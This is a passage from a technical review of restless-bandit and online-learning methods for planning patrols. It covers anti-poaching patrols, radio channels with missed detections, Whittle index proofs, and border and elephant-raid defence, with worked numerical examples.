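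Poaching is different because a busy area can produce a find on every visit, and each patrol reduces later finds. Take an area at the ranger post that is known to be quiet today and will get a patrol tomorrow. Assume that rangers find signs on 60% of days in a busy area and never report false ones. The only decision is whether to send a patrol today as well:

| | Patrol today | No patrol today |
|---|---|---|
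| Expected finds today | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that the area is busy tomorrow | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Expected finds tomorrow | 0.06 | 0.18 |

A defender rewarded for each find keeps the patrol away today because this triples the expected number of finds, while one penalized for poaching sends the patrol to cut the chance of a busy day of poaching by two thirds.

The same conflict appears in Qian and colleagues' invented pair of targets, where a patrol must always go somewhere. Suppose the believed probability of high intensity is 0.5 at each target and β = 0.9. The first column of figures below gives the discounted finds from two patrols. The second gives the discounted number of rounds at high intensity, summed over both targets, in the second and third rounds, which are the two that the patrols can affect.

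| First patrol | Second patrol | Finds | High-intensity rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target 0 | Target 0 after a find, otherwise target 1 | 1.01 | 1.97 |
| Target 0 | Target 1 | 0.99 | 1.88 |
| Target 1 | Target 1 | 0.93 | 1.61 |
| Target 1 | Target 0 | 0.91 | 1.82 |
| Target 0 | Target 0 | 0.83 | 2.09 |

The plan that maximizes finds produces 0.08 more finds than patrolling target 1 twice, but also 0.36 more high-intensity rounds. Patrolling target 1 twice is therefore the better of the two if the penalty for a high-intensity round is more than about 22% of the value of a find.

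If high intensity does equal damage at both targets and finds earn no reward, the patrol should stay at target 1 forever. Each patrol there lowers the chance of high intensity in the next round by 0.30, and the discounted benefit totals 0.37 over all later rounds. A patrol at target 0 lowers that chance by at most 0.05, and although the effect fades more slowly, its discounted total is no more than 0.24. This reverses the verdict that the myopic policy fails on this pair because it spends too much time at target 1. The result depends on discounting and on equal damage at the two targets. In the undiscounted long run, an average of 0.93 targets are at high intensity if the patrol always goes to target 1, compared with 0.95 if it always goes to target 0.

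The patrol model can accommodate this aim by replacing the reward R(o) with a penalty for each level of intensity, applied at every target in every round. A patrol does not change the current round's penalty, so it is valuable only for its effect on later rounds. The first indexability condition, β ≤ 0.5, still applies because its proof does not depend on the rewards. The second does not carry over directly because its proof relies on the expected reward from a patrol in the current round.

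### The case for counting catches

The main argument for rewarding catches is that rangers can record them. They can't record poaching in areas they don't visit, so a damage total has to be estimated from the model's beliefs. If the model overestimates detection, it will also underestimate the damage, and there is no recorded total to correct it. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) plans patrols as a game in which rangers get 1 point for each attack they thwart. Accounting for uncertainty in the poaching forecasts increased snare detections by 30% on average. A snare that rangers remove can no longer kill an animal, so this score also measures some of the harm prevented.

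But it leaves out deterrence, for which there is some field evidence. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021) analyzes records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda and finds that more past patrolling makes poaching less likely. The records contain only what rangers detected, mostly snares, so the analysis has to separate two opposite effects of patrolling. Current patrols make rangers more likely to find and record existing snares, while earlier patrols make poachers less likely to set them.

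*Game Theory on the Ground* (2020) also finds that patrols deter poachers, beyond the direct effect of removing snares. The most measurable deterrent was past detection of illegal activity, which suggests that finding snares deters poachers more than walking extra kilometres does. This brings the two aims closer together, because a catch today may prevent poaching later. The patrol model omits this effect, since T1 is the same whether or not a patrol finds anything. The 2020 study also found that patrols displace some poaching to other areas, so a score based on catches would reward rangers for finding the displaced poachers even if total poaching had not changed.

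A post could avoid some of these problems by planning to reduce estimated damage and using catches to test the estimates. If the model predicts finds on 30% of patrols in an area but rangers report them on 10%, the model's matrices or beliefs are probably wrong. The post could investigate the difference without rewarding anyone for letting poaching build up.

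## Radio channels with missed detections

Radio engineers have studied a version of the patrol problem in which detection can fail in only one direction. A radio user without a licence wants to transmit on n licensed channels while their owners are silent, but can sense only k of them per round. Each channel switches at random between free and busy, whatever the user does. If a transmission succeeds, the receiver sends an acknowledgement, which proves that the channel was free. Without an acknowledgement, the channel may have been busy, or it may have been free without the user detecting it. Niño-Mora gives the most detailed analysis of indexability under this kind of noise, but not a complete proof.

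In the notation of the aircraft model, a free channel stays free with probability $q_1$, a busy one becomes free with probability $q_0$, and p is the belief that a channel is free. States tend to persist, so $q_1>q_0$. Using a free channel succeeds with probability κ, and using a busy one never does. With busy in the first row and success in the second column, the observation matrix is

$$O=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1-\kappa&\kappa\end{pmatrix}$$

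Each success earns one point in the examples below, so a use earns κp on average.

The probability κ depends on the user's caution as well as on the sensor. Suppose the sensor reads "busy" on 20% of free channels and "free" on 10% of busy ones. If licence holders tolerate a transmission on 10% of the occasions when the sensed channel is busy, the user can simply follow the sensor, and κ is 0.8. If they tolerate only 5%, the user must stay silent after half of the "free" readings, and κ drops to 0.4. Engineers call a "busy" reading on a free channel a false alarm because the sensor is meant to detect the licence holder, but here it is a missed detection because the user is looking for a free channel. The model treats silence and a collision as the same failure, although a collision would prove that the channel was busy.

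### Snares and acknowledgements

Finding a fresh snare proves poaching, but a patrol that finds none may have missed one. In this respect, a free channel corresponds to an area where poachers are active, and an acknowledgement corresponds to finding a snare.

The comparison fails where rangers mistake old traces for fresh ones, because the second entry in the first row of O is then positive. It also fails because sensing a channel does not change it, so T1 and T0 are the same matrix and resting a channel does not make it more productive. A patrol that finds poachers tends to drive them off, whereas a radio user who finds a free channel has good reason to return to it.

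### Beliefs after a success and after a failure

After a success the next belief is $q_1$, whatever it was before. After a failure it is

$$p'=q_0+(q_1-q_0)\,\frac{(1-\kappa)p}{1-\kappa p}$$

This update has the same form as the one after an empty search for a hidden launcher, except that a success here starts a new run instead of ending the search.

One of Niño-Mora's examples has $q_0=0.25$, $q_1=0.85$, κ = 0.8 and β = 0.95. A channel that nobody has used for a long time is free with probability 0.625, so an attempt to use it succeeds half the time. If the attempt fails, Bayes' rule lowers the belief that the channel is free to 0.125/0.5 = 0.25. The channel may change state before the next period, which raises the belief to 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.40.

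| Failures since the last success | Belief with κ = 0.8 | Belief with perfect detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Very many | 0.30 | 0.25 |

A failure right after a success is weak evidence that the channel was busy, because there is still a 53% chance that it was free and the user missed it.

Using a channel does not change the average next belief. From 0.625, half the weight goes to 0.85 and half to 0.40, which averages to 0.625, the same as the belief after a rest. Half of the aircraft argument therefore still applies. The single-channel value is still convex in the belief, so information never lowers it, and using a channel is optimal whenever κp is at least the subsidy. A channel's index, if it has one, is therefore never below its expected immediate reward. This lower bound does not hold for the wildlife targets,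 because a patrol there reduces later finds.

### Why a miss complicates the proof

The other half of the argument assumed that the value of a visit is linear in p, which is no longer true when a use can miss. Any replacement argument must handle long sequences that mix uses and rests.

Take a user who uses the channel whenever the belief exceeds a cutoff, and suppose that every use fails. In the example, a cutoff below about 0.297 means that the user never stops, because even endless failures leave the belief above it. With a cutoff of 0.625 or more, the user never returns after stopping, because a rested channel never climbs past 0.625 from below. In between, uses and rests alternate forever, in a pattern that depends on the cutoff:

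| Cutoff | Pattern that repeated failures settle into |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.297 | Use in every round |
| 0.335 to 0.451 | Use, rest |
| 0.466 to 0.530 | Use, rest, rest |
| 0.625 and above | Rest in every round |

The gaps between these rows contain further patterns. For example, some cutoffs between 0.451 and 0.466 produce the pattern use, rest, use, rest, rest. Between any two patterns there is another that mixes them, so there are infinitely many patterns. At some isolated cutoffs, the sequence never repeats. Successes interrupt these sequences at random and reset the belief to 0.85.

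The user's expected total reward and expected number of uses can both jump whenever the cutoff passes a belief that the channel can reach. Both are step functions of the cutoff, with infinitely many steps in the middle region, and a proof of indexability has to account for all of them.

A failure can also push two beliefs apart. Beliefs of 0.80 and 0.85 become 0.517 and 0.569 after a failure, so the difference grows from 0.050 to 0.052. Proofs that bound how steeply the value rises with the belief have to allow for this, and tend to do so by limiting β. Niño-Mora instead measures beliefs in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Every update brings beliefs closer together on that scale, which makes it possible to use a complete classification of the patterns from Dance and Silander's work on tracking with noisy measurements.

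### What the earlier conditions exclude

The example has a persistence ($q_1-q_0$) of 0.6, so it does not meet the conditions in the 2016 paper on hidden Markov bandits, which are β below 1/3 and persistence of at most 1/5.

Liu, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Restless Bandits with Imperfect Observations*, study the same radio channels. As Niño-Mora summarizes their results, the channels are indexable for β ≤ 1/2, and a threshold policy is optimal for persistent channels if

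$$\beta\le\frac{1}{(2+\kappa)(q_1-q_0)}$$

The second limit is about 0.60 in the example, and it approaches 1/3 for very persistent channels with few misses.

A condition by Wang and colleagues restricts the misses instead of β. The probability of missing a free channel may be at most

$$\frac{q_0(1-q_1)}{(1-q_0)\,q_1}$$

which is 0.059 in the example, where the actual probability is 0.2. For a channel with $q_0=0.01$ and $q_1=0.91$, the limit is 0.001. Niño-Mora also objects that the proof leaves several steps implicit where one pattern of uses gives way to another.

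The example is ordinary, but it fails all of these conditions. These conditions exclude the cases where planning ahead matters most, in which users are patient and channels stay free for a while once found.

### Extra reward per extra use

Niño-Mora's partial-conservation-law method replaces the two steps of the aircraft proof, a threshold policy and a cutoff that rises with the subsidy, with conditions on two totals. Let F(p, z) be the expected discounted reward from a channel that starts at belief p under cutoff z, and let W(p, z) be the expected discounted number of uses, known as work. Let ΔF and ΔW be what each total gains if the user uses the channel today instead of resting it, and follows the cutoff from tomorrow on. The candidate for the index is the ratio of the two when the belief is exactly at the cutoff:

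$$m(p)=\frac{\Delta F(p,p)}{\Delta W(p,p)}$$

At p = 0.625 in the example, a rested channel never rises above the cutoff, so resting it today means never using it again. A use today succeeds with probability 0.5, and after a success the user continues until the first failure, which drops the belief to 0.57. Each further use succeeds with probability 0.68. The run that follows a success is therefore worth 0.68/(1 − 0.95 × 0.68) = 1.92 points and takes 1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.68) = 2.82 uses, so

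$$\Delta F=0.5+0.95\times0.5\times1.92=1.41,\qquad \Delta W=1+0.95\times0.5\times2.82=2.34$$

The ratio is 0.60 points per use, 20% above the 0.50 expected from today's use alone. With perfect detection, the same channel would have an index of 0.79, 27% above its expected reward of 0.625. Misses reduce both the immediate reward and the value of the information.

At p = 0.5, the alternative to using the channel today is using it tomorrow, because one rest raises the belief to 0.55. Using it today therefore adds only 0.58 discounted uses and 0.27 points, or 0.47 points per discounted use.

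The method requires three conditions:

1. ΔW(p, z) is positive for every belief and every cutoff, so a use today always adds to the total work.
2. The ratio m(p) is continuous and never falls as p rises.
3. When the cutoff rises, the reward lost equals the work saved, priced at m:

$$F(p,z_2)-F(p,z_1)=\int_{(z_1,z_2]}m(z)\,dW(p,z)$$

At a cutoff of 1, the user never uses the channel. Lowering the cutoff adds uses, which earn m(z) points each at cutoff z. By the second condition, the most rewarding uses are added first, so a user charged λ per use should stop lowering the cutoff where m(z) = λ. A higher charge means stopping earlier, which leaves more beliefs passive, as indexability requires. The first condition deals with departures from the cutoff in a single round. An extra use changes the user's net reward by ΔW(ΔF/ΔW − λ), so if ΔW is positive, the use raises net reward only when ΔF/ΔW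 exceeds λ. A general theorem that Niño-Mora published in 2020 makes this argument rigorous, proving that the cutoff is optimal among all policies and that m is the Whittle index.

### What is proved and what rests on computation

Niño-Mora proves all three conditions for cutoffs outside the middle region, which runs from 0.297 to 0.625 in the example. Inside that region, the first two conditions remain unproved. The third follows from them because a channel can reach only countably many beliefs. The theorem needs the conditions at every cutoff, so the partial proof does not yet show that the example is indexable. The gap also matters in practice, because when the user rests a channel after a few failures, the belief about it rises through this region and stays there until the next use.

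Niño-Mora therefore tested the two conditions numerically on 30,184 combinations of $q_0$, persistence, κ and β, with β from 0.1 to 0.99. The first test covered 14,641 pairs of belief and cutoff for each combination, or about 442 million values of ΔW. All were at least 1 − β, and the condition requires only that they be positive. The second test covered about 2,400 values of m for each combination and showed no decrease. The smallest increase between neighbouring points was about 10⁻¹⁰, close to the accuracy of the calculation, but those points were only about three billionths apart, so the slope there was not unusually small.

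These tests would very probably have found a large violation, but they could have missed a small one between grid points because the staircase has infinitely many steps. Niño-Mora conjectures that the conditions hold for every persistent channel, every κ and every β below 1.

### Simulations with up to 1,600 channels

The index and myopic policies would choose the same channels if all were alike, so Niño-Mora simulated mixtures of two types, at β = 0.99. Both types are free 10% to 17% of the time in the long run, but one switches slowly and the user often misses it (κ of 0.55 or 0.70), while the other switches quickly and the user rarely misses it (κ = 0.95). Three of the four slow types have $q_0$ below 0.05, a range the numerical tests did not cover. The simulations covered 4,320 cases, combining 12 pairs of types, nine mixtures, eight levels of capacity and five system sizes from 100 to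 1,600 channels.

The index policy had the highest average reward in 96.9% of cases, and the myopic policy in the rest. Compared with the myopic policy, the index policy earned between 0.9% less and 69% more, with an average gain of about 15.5%. One pair of channel types suggests why the index policy usually earns more. After a long rest, the expected reward is 0.07 points on the slow channel and 0.11 on the fast one, so the myopic policy chooses the fast one. But a success on the slow channel gives a 64% chance of another in the next round, compared with 19% on the fast one.

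The rewards were still well below the relaxed upper bound. The index policy's shortfall averaged 14.5% and ranged from 5.7% to 39%, while the myopic policy's averaged 24.2%. Capacity made the largest difference. The index policy's average shortfall was about 30% when the user could sense one channel in twenty and 7% when the user could sense half of them.

Part of this shortfall probably arises because the simulations stop after 300 rounds, while the bound covers infinitely many. At β = 0.99, the rounds after the 300th carry about 5% of the total weight, so even an optimal policy would appear to fall short by up to that much. The smallest shortfalls may therefore be almost entirely an artefact, and the true average shortfall is probably nearer 10%.

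The average shortfall barely changed with more channels, from 14.53% with 100 to 14.42% with 1,600, so the experiments give no evidence that the index policy becomes optimal as n grows. They are not good evidence against it either, because the bound may be loose at every size. All channels start at a belief of 0.5, far above their long-run level, so the chances are best in the first round. As in the launcher hunt, the relaxed planner can use every channel in that round, but a real user cannot, however many channels there are. Weber and Weiss's limit theorem does not resolve the question, since it concerns long-run average reward.

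### Other kinds of target

Niño-Mora's channels have two states and no false successes. *PCL-Indexability and Whittle Index for Restless Bandits with General Observation Models* (Liu, Jia and Zhang, 2023) allows any number of states and an observation matrix in which any state can be mistaken for any other, as in the patrol model. The paper extends the conservation-law method to the countable set of beliefs that a target can reach, and computes the index by treating nearly identical beliefs as one. The method yields an index only if the target meets the conservation-law conditions, and the paper doesn't prove that targets meet them in general. Its targets also change in the same way whether or not anyone observes them, so the model still leaves out deterrence.

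With more than two states, the method has a further problem even under perfect detection. Liu and Jia point out that no one knows how to put the beliefs in a single order, so there is no cutoff to raise or lower. *Relaxed Indexability and Index Policy for Partially Observable Restless Bandits* (Liu, 2021) weakens the definition of indexability to address this. Roughly, the planner replaces the unknown boundary between visiting and resting with a simple approximate one, then solves a small set of linear equations to find a subsidy that makes the two actions equally good under that rule.

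Liu and Jia's t-round look-ahead brings this relaxed index closer to the exact one. In a three-target example with β = 0.9999, looking ahead two rounds was enough to rank the targets correctly. Their theorem gives a much weaker guarantee at this β. It assumes exact indexability, and its error bound is proportional to $\beta^t$, which falls by only a tenth in a thousand rounds.

Meshram and colleagues prove exact indexability for some three-state targets that the planner sees perfectly when visiting. Their condition combines β with the distance between the belief after a visit and the belief after a rest. If that distance is always small, a higher subsidy adds about the same value from tomorrow on whichever action the planner takes today, so its effect on today's choice comes mainly from the subsidy collected today. The condition can hold with β close to 1, but only for targets that a visit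 hardly changes and whose current state is a weak predictor of the next. Krishna and colleagues' threshold conditions apply to any number of states but do not establish indexability.

A proof without any such restriction exists for a model of patients who may stop taking their medicine. *A belief-state restless bandit model for treatment adherence* (Niño-Mora and Pellitero García, 2026) assumes that a health worker's call gets a patient back on treatment at once, whatever the patient was doing before. The chance of a lapse by the next round is then the same after every call to a patient of a given type, so the belief restarts from the same point and follows a fixed path until the next call. This allows all three conservation-law conditions to be proved for every β below 1.

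Missed detections would do no harm in this model, because what the worker learns during a call doesn't affect the next belief. Unlike the radio user, the planner earns a point in every round for each patient on treatment, whether or not the worker calls them. This corresponds to penalizing damage instead of counting catches.

For a patient nobody has called for a long time, the index is

$$\frac{x}{1-\beta\rho}$$

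where x is the belief that the patient has lapsed and ρ is the persistence without calls. Suppose β = 0.95. One type of patient lapses with probability 0.1 per round and recovers unaided with probability 0.05, so x = 0.67, ρ = 0.85 and the index is 3.5. Another lapses with probability 0.4 and recovers with probability 0.1, so x = 0.80, ρ = 0.5 and the index is 1.5. The myopic policy calls the second patient, who is more likely to have lapsed, but the benefit of that call fades within a few rounds. In the simulations of Niño-Mora and Pellitero García, the myopic policy did much worse than the index policy in some cases where calls were scarce.

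The next table compares the models by what a visit reveals and what it changes:

| Target | Errors during a visit | Effect of a visit | Range of β with a proof of indexability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft site | None | None | Every β below 1 |
| Patient | Make no difference | Full reset | Every β below 1 |
| Three-state target | None | Some change | Up to nearly 1, if a visit shifts the belief little |
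| Radio channel | Misses | None | Up to 1/2, or higher with very few misses |
| Wildlife area with two levels | Misses and false alarms | Some change | Up to 1/2, or higher with fast changes and strong deterrence |

The unrestricted proofs cover targets for which the belief after a visit does not depend on the belief before it, because the visit either reveals everything or resets the target. A ranger patrol does neither. At β = 0.9, none of these results covers the slow wildlife target that Qian and colleagues made up, which has noisy signals and poachers who rarely leave.

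## Patrols against attackers whose behaviour is unknown

The planning methods so far assume that each target changes independently of the others, according to fixed transition matrices that the defender knows. Poachers can break all of these assumptions by moving from a patrolled area to a neighbouring one, changing their habits when the rangers change theirs, and appearing in places that have no records.

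### Poachers who move next door

Qian and colleagues write that frequent patrols in one area will very likely make its poachers switch to other areas, and that poachers gradually notice neglected areas and move in. In their model, however, an area's transitions depend only on its own intensity and on whether it is patrolled. T0 can include an average inflow of displaced poachers, but that inflow is the same whether or not there were poachers nearby to displace.

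Suppose that a single gang works in area A or area B, and that the post has one patrol. Overnight, the gang moves to the other area with probability 0.4 if a patrol visited its area that day, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. A patrol in the gang's area finds signs with probability 0.6, and there are no false alarms. With a long enough log, the post would learn these matrices for each area, with quiet in the first row and column:

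$$T_0=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}\quad T_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The gang works every day wherever the patrols go, so the number of busy areas is always 1. If the post treated the areas as independent, it would mistakenly infer strong deterrence. It would conclude that a second daily patrol would cut the average number of busy areas from 1 to 0.4, and that withdrawing the only patrol would raise it to 1.6.

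The separate beliefs also go wrong from day to day. Suppose the gang is equally likely to be in either area and the patrol goes to A. The table gives the chance that the gang is in each area the next morning:

| Finding in A | Area A | Area B, separate beliefs | Area B, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Nothing | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

After finding signs in A, the post would send its next patrol to B, even though the gang is more likely to be in A. The 0.65 figure is the correct average over the two findings, but it is wrong after either one.

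It is hard to say how much poachers move in response to patrols. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* estimates the effect from patrol records in Queen Elizabeth National Park. On the paper's normalized scale, one more unit of past patrolling in a square kilometre multiplies the odds of finding illegal activity there by 0.91, while one more unit in the surrounding squares doubles them. A 20% chance of a find would fall to 18% in the first case and rise to 33% in the second.

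Displacement is one explanation for this, but rangers may also send more patrols to a district where poaching is already rising, and then find more poaching in all its squares. The analysis allows for permanent differences between squares but not for temporary rises across a district. *Game Theory on the Ground* has the same problem in a stronger form, because it uses past finds in neighbouring squares instead of past patrolling. Snares found in a neighbouring square last season are a sign that poachers are active in the area, whether or not a patrol drove them from one square to the next.

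### What a link does to the decomposition

With Whittle's method, the post can plan for each area separately only because each area's signal and next belief do not depend on what happens in the other areas, as Krishna and colleagues' equation for this step shows.

The areas can't be treated separately with the gang, because a quiet area A becomes busy with probability 0.4 if B gets a patrol and 0.1 if B doesn't. Even if the post could send any number of patrols, it couldn't write down T0 for A until it had decided whether to patrol B. A penalty per patrol can replace the limit on patrols, but it can't remove this link between the areas. An index for A would depend on the plan for B, and the value from the separate problems might no longer be an upper bound.

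Links between areas can reduce the number of joint states. With one gang in n areas, the joint state is the gang's location, so there are n states instead of $2^n$. Three identical gangs in ten areas have 220 possible arrangements, compared with 1,024 joint states for ten independent areas. But three patrols still have 120 possible placements, each with up to eight signal patterns.

Researchers have recently begun to plan for linked arms directly. In *Reinforcement learning with combinatorial actions for coupled restless bandits*, Xu, Wilder and colleagues (2025) let one action affect several arms and limit which actions can be combined, such as when a worker must follow a connected route. They train a neural network to estimate the long-run value of any joint action, then write the network as constraints in an integer program and solve it to find the best feasible action. Across four kinds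 of problem, this method earned on average 24.8% more reward than existing methods. Patrols that push poachers into neighbouring areas would fit this format, but the method needs known transition probabilities and visible states.

*Networked Restless Multi-Arm Bandits with Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and Wang, 2025) models arms that influence each other through a network, as when a habit spreads among friends. On real network data, its learned policy beat methods that ignore the network. Spreading is the opposite of displacement, though, because a busy neighbour makes an arm more likely to become busy but does not become quiet itself.

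### Rules that an attacker can learn

An index policy chooses the same targets whenever the beliefs are the same, so an attacker who works out the rule can avoid the patrol. *Strategy Synthesis in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (2015) has an example with three places, one patrol and attacks that take two rounds. Under a fixed rotation, an attacker who strikes as the patrol leaves always finishes before it returns. If the patrol instead chooses among the three places at random each round, it catches any attack with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, however long the attacker has watched.

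A predictable patrol is harmful when an attack can finish before the next check and leave no one to catch. Liu and Zhao's optimal queue for identical computers is also a fixed rotation when k divides n, but its predictability does little harm because an infection lasts until the next check. With six computers and two checks per round, a perfectly timed infection lasts three rounds, which is also the average under random checks.

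Patrols that respond to findings are harder to predict, but an attacker may be able to influence them. In Qian and colleagues' hypothetical two-target example, the myopic policy can leave target 0 unpatrolled for more than 30 rounds after one patrol there finds nothing, so a gang could gain that time by lying low for a single round.

Whether poachers can do this depends on what they see. *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter* (2019) assumes an attacker who can watch the patrols for as long as he likes, and *Minimizing Expected Intrusion Detection Time in Adversarial Patrolling* (2022) assumes one who also learns the next destination as soon as the patrol sets out. Poachers in a large park probably know much less. *Game Theory on the Ground* reports only 111 direct sightings of poachers among 89,491 patrol observations from Queen Elizabeth over seven years, and suggests that poachers notice patrols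 mainly when their snares disappear.

A post could make its patrols less predictable by choosing at random among areas with nearly equal indices. If the indices are right, these patrols would protect the areas almost as well. But any new rule may change the poachers' behaviour. The matrices describe how poachers responded to the old patrols, and when the schedule changes, a gang that used to return after two quiet days might wait for four or return immediately.

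### Border patrols that learn from arrests

Alternatively, a defender can learn from catches alone, without a model of the attacker. *Online Learning Methods for Border Patrol Resource Allocation* (Klíma, Kiekintveld and Lisý, 2014) simulates a border with eight zones, one patrol and ten people who try to cross in each round. The patrol catches everyone in its zone and sees nothing elsewhere.

They compare three learning rules. The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) goes to the zone with the highest value of

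$$\bar{x}_j+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_j}}$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the average reward so far in zone j, $N_j$ is the number of visits there and t is the number of rounds. As in POMCP, the second term is a bonus for rarely tried options. Sliding-window UCB uses only recent rounds. EXP3 chooses at random, gives more weight to zones that have paid well, and reserves a fixed share of its choices for pure exploration. UCB has guarantees for rewards with fixed distributions, and EXP3 for rewards that an adversary sets. The border study itself tests them only by simulation.

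A random patrol catches 12.5% of those who cross. Against attackers with fixed habits, sliding-window UCB caught up to 23%, about as many as a patrol that always stood in the busiest zone. Against attackers who adapted to past patrols, its best result was 29%. These adaptive attackers crowd together because they all shift towards the zone that currently looks best to them. Attackers who spread evenly over the zones would be harder to catch, since any patrol would then catch only 12.5%.

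The results depend heavily on tuning. With a window of 5,000 rounds, the same rule caught 29% of the adaptive attackers when it explored a lot and 12.7% when it explored little. For the comparison, Klíma and colleagues used the settings that had done best against the adaptive attackers. A real border force would have to choose its settings before it knew its opponents. Each simulation lasted 10,000 rounds, which is 27 years of daily decisions or 14 months of hourly ones.

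### The hidden-state model against UCB and EXP3

Qian and colleagues object that UCB leaves out the effect of patrols on poachers. At the ranger post, the chance of a find in an area is about 18% under daily patrols but 48% after a long absence, so no single average describes it. After 100 visits at the lower rate, one more find raises the average by less than 0.01, so UCB's estimate would take a long time to reflect the higher chance after a rest. A sliding window drops old visits sooner but still doesn't account for how long the area had rested.

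They object that EXP3 makes no use of regularities in how poachers respond, which makes it inefficient. In the border simulations, the EXP3 setting that did best against adaptive attackers made 70% of its choices at random.

Qian and colleagues tested this argument with simulated attackers. They let each method learn for 100, 500 or 1,000 rounds, then measured its discounted reward over 20 rounds. After 100 rounds of learning, the hidden-state model, with matrices estimated by expectation-maximization, earned about as much as UCB and more than sliding-window UCB, EXP3 and random patrols. With more learning, it clearly outperformed all four.

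This supports the reply only for attackers like the simulated ones, and the paper does not describe how those attackers choose their targets. If they respond to patrols in a regular way and don't move between targets, the test satisfies the assumptions that are in doubt. The settings of the rival rules also matter, as the border study showed. At one round a day, the advantage appears sometime between the fourth month and the end of the second year.

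### Guarantees against any attacker

*Playing Repeated Security Games with No Prior Knowledge* (Xu, Tran-Thanh and Jennings, 2016) makes almost no assumptions about the attacker, who may know every past patrol but not the current one. The attacker hits up to m targets per round. The defender gains $r_i(t)$, between 0 and 1, by protecting target i in round t, and this gain is zero if that target is not attacked. The defender sees the gain only at protected targets.

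Their rule, FPL-UE, works as follows:

1. Keep a running total of the estimated gains for each target.
2. In most rounds, add random noise to each total and protect the k targets with the highest results. In a small share of rounds, choose at random instead.
3. Divide each observed gain by the probability that the rule would have protected that target, and add the result to the total. This corrects for rarely visited targets. The defender estimates the probability by repeating the random choice on a computer until the target comes up.

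The guarantee concerns regret, the difference between the gains of the best fixed set S of k targets, chosen with hindsight, and those of the sets $S_t$ that the rule protected:

$$R_T=\max_{S}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i\in S}r_i(t)-E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i\in S_t}r_i(t)\right]$$

Over T rounds, regret is at most of order $\sqrt{kmT\min(m,k)\log n}$, so the average per round falls towards zero, though it may fall slowly. For 100 targets, ten patrols and one attack per round, the full bound after 1,000 rounds is 0.57 points per round, out of a maximum possible gain of 1. The bound would reach 0.05 after about 360 years of daily patrols. Actual regret can be much lower than the bound. In simulations with 15 attacks per round, regret against the hardest attackers was about 1.2 points per round, compared with a bound of about 6.

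FPL-UE is also guaranteed to gain at least k/n of what a defender who knows each attack in advance would gain, minus a term of order $\sqrt{T}$. This result adds little, because a defender who picks k targets at random every round achieves the same share without subtracting that term.

A larger limitation is that regret treats the attacks as fixed. The best fixed set is credited with every attack that took place there, although the attacker would have behaved differently if patrols had always stayed there. If a gang always works in whichever of two areas the patrol did not visit yesterday, a random patrol catches it on half of all days. The patrol's regret is zero over the long run, because either area, scored against the same attacks, also had the gang half the time. But a patrol that stayed in one area would catch nobody, while one that alternated would catch the gang every day. A defender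 can have no regret and still miss half the available catches, because regret leaves out the response to patrols that Qian and colleagues try to model.

### Graded effort and similar terrain

In *Dual-Mandate Patrols*, Xu, Bondi and colleagues (2021) again assume that attackers have fixed habits, but use more of what rangers know. The defender divides patrol hours among areas instead of choosing k of them, and learns whether patrols found anything in each area they visited. The chance of finding something is zero without patrols, rises with patrol hours, and is similar in areas with similar features, such as distance to a river, forest cover and animal density.

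The LIZARD rule calculates an upper confidence bound for each level of effort in each area, then solves an integer program to divide the patrol hours. With 100 areas and ten levels, it tracks 1,000 averages instead of one for each of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible plans. It also uses results from similar areas to set bounds for areas it has never visited. Suppose that after 500 rounds, 10 of 100 patrols in one area have found something. The bound there is 0.10 + 0.31 = 0.41. If an unvisited area differs from it by 0.1 in features, and the chance of a find can change by at most as much as the features do, the bound for the unvisited area is at most 0.51.

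A version that gradually refines its effort levels has regret that grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, again compared with the best fixed plan. For the tests, the researchers fitted a model of finds to patrol records from Srepok, a wildlife sanctuary in Cambodia, and simulated 500 days of patrols. They scored each rule on a scale where 0 is the performance of a fixed plan based on a short and uneven patrol history, and 100 is the optimum. With 25 areas and one team, LIZARD scored 93 and a similar rule that ignores terrain scored 57. With 100 areas and ten teams, they scored 72 and 49. MINION, a hybrid that includes FPL-UE, scored below 0 in all eight comparisons on the Srepok data.

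That last result shows how much worse a method that guards against every possible attacker can perform when the attacker does not adapt. It does not cover poachers who do adapt. The simulated poachers neither avoid patrols nor move to neighbouring areas, although an earlier Ugandan study led by Lily Xu, the lead author, reported both behaviours. *Dual-Mandate Patrols* says that poachers would need the patrol data to predict patrols with the algorithm. But poachers could also predict patrols without it, by watching the same teams return to the same waterhole.

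### Elephants at a linked boundary

*Online Learning of Strategic Defense against Ecological Adversaries under Partial Observability* (Purathekandy and Subramani, 2026) treats crop-raiding elephants as the attackers. Guards stand along a boundary between forest and farmland, divided into 57 segments. They see the elephants they turn back. Elsewhere, the defender learns only the total crop damage, because elephants can reach the same field through several segments.

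The rule, HERDS, adapts FPL-UE to this feedback. It divides the damage equally among all unguarded segments, which avoids attributing all of it to the wrong segment but doesn't distinguish between them within a round. It sends some guards to explore random segments and the rest to the segments with the highest estimates. The share of guards that explore is the latest damage divided by the worst damage so far, rounded down to a whole number of guards. With six guards and damage at half the worst so far, three explore.

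Purathekandy and Subramani state that regret grows more slowly than T as long as the exploring share stays below some constant. Their bound does not support this, because it includes the sum of the exploring shares over all rounds, which grows in proportion to T if the share stays constant. In the appendix, they get a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ by assuming that the share shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. The rule does not ensure this, because half the guards keep exploring for as long as elephants do half the record damage.

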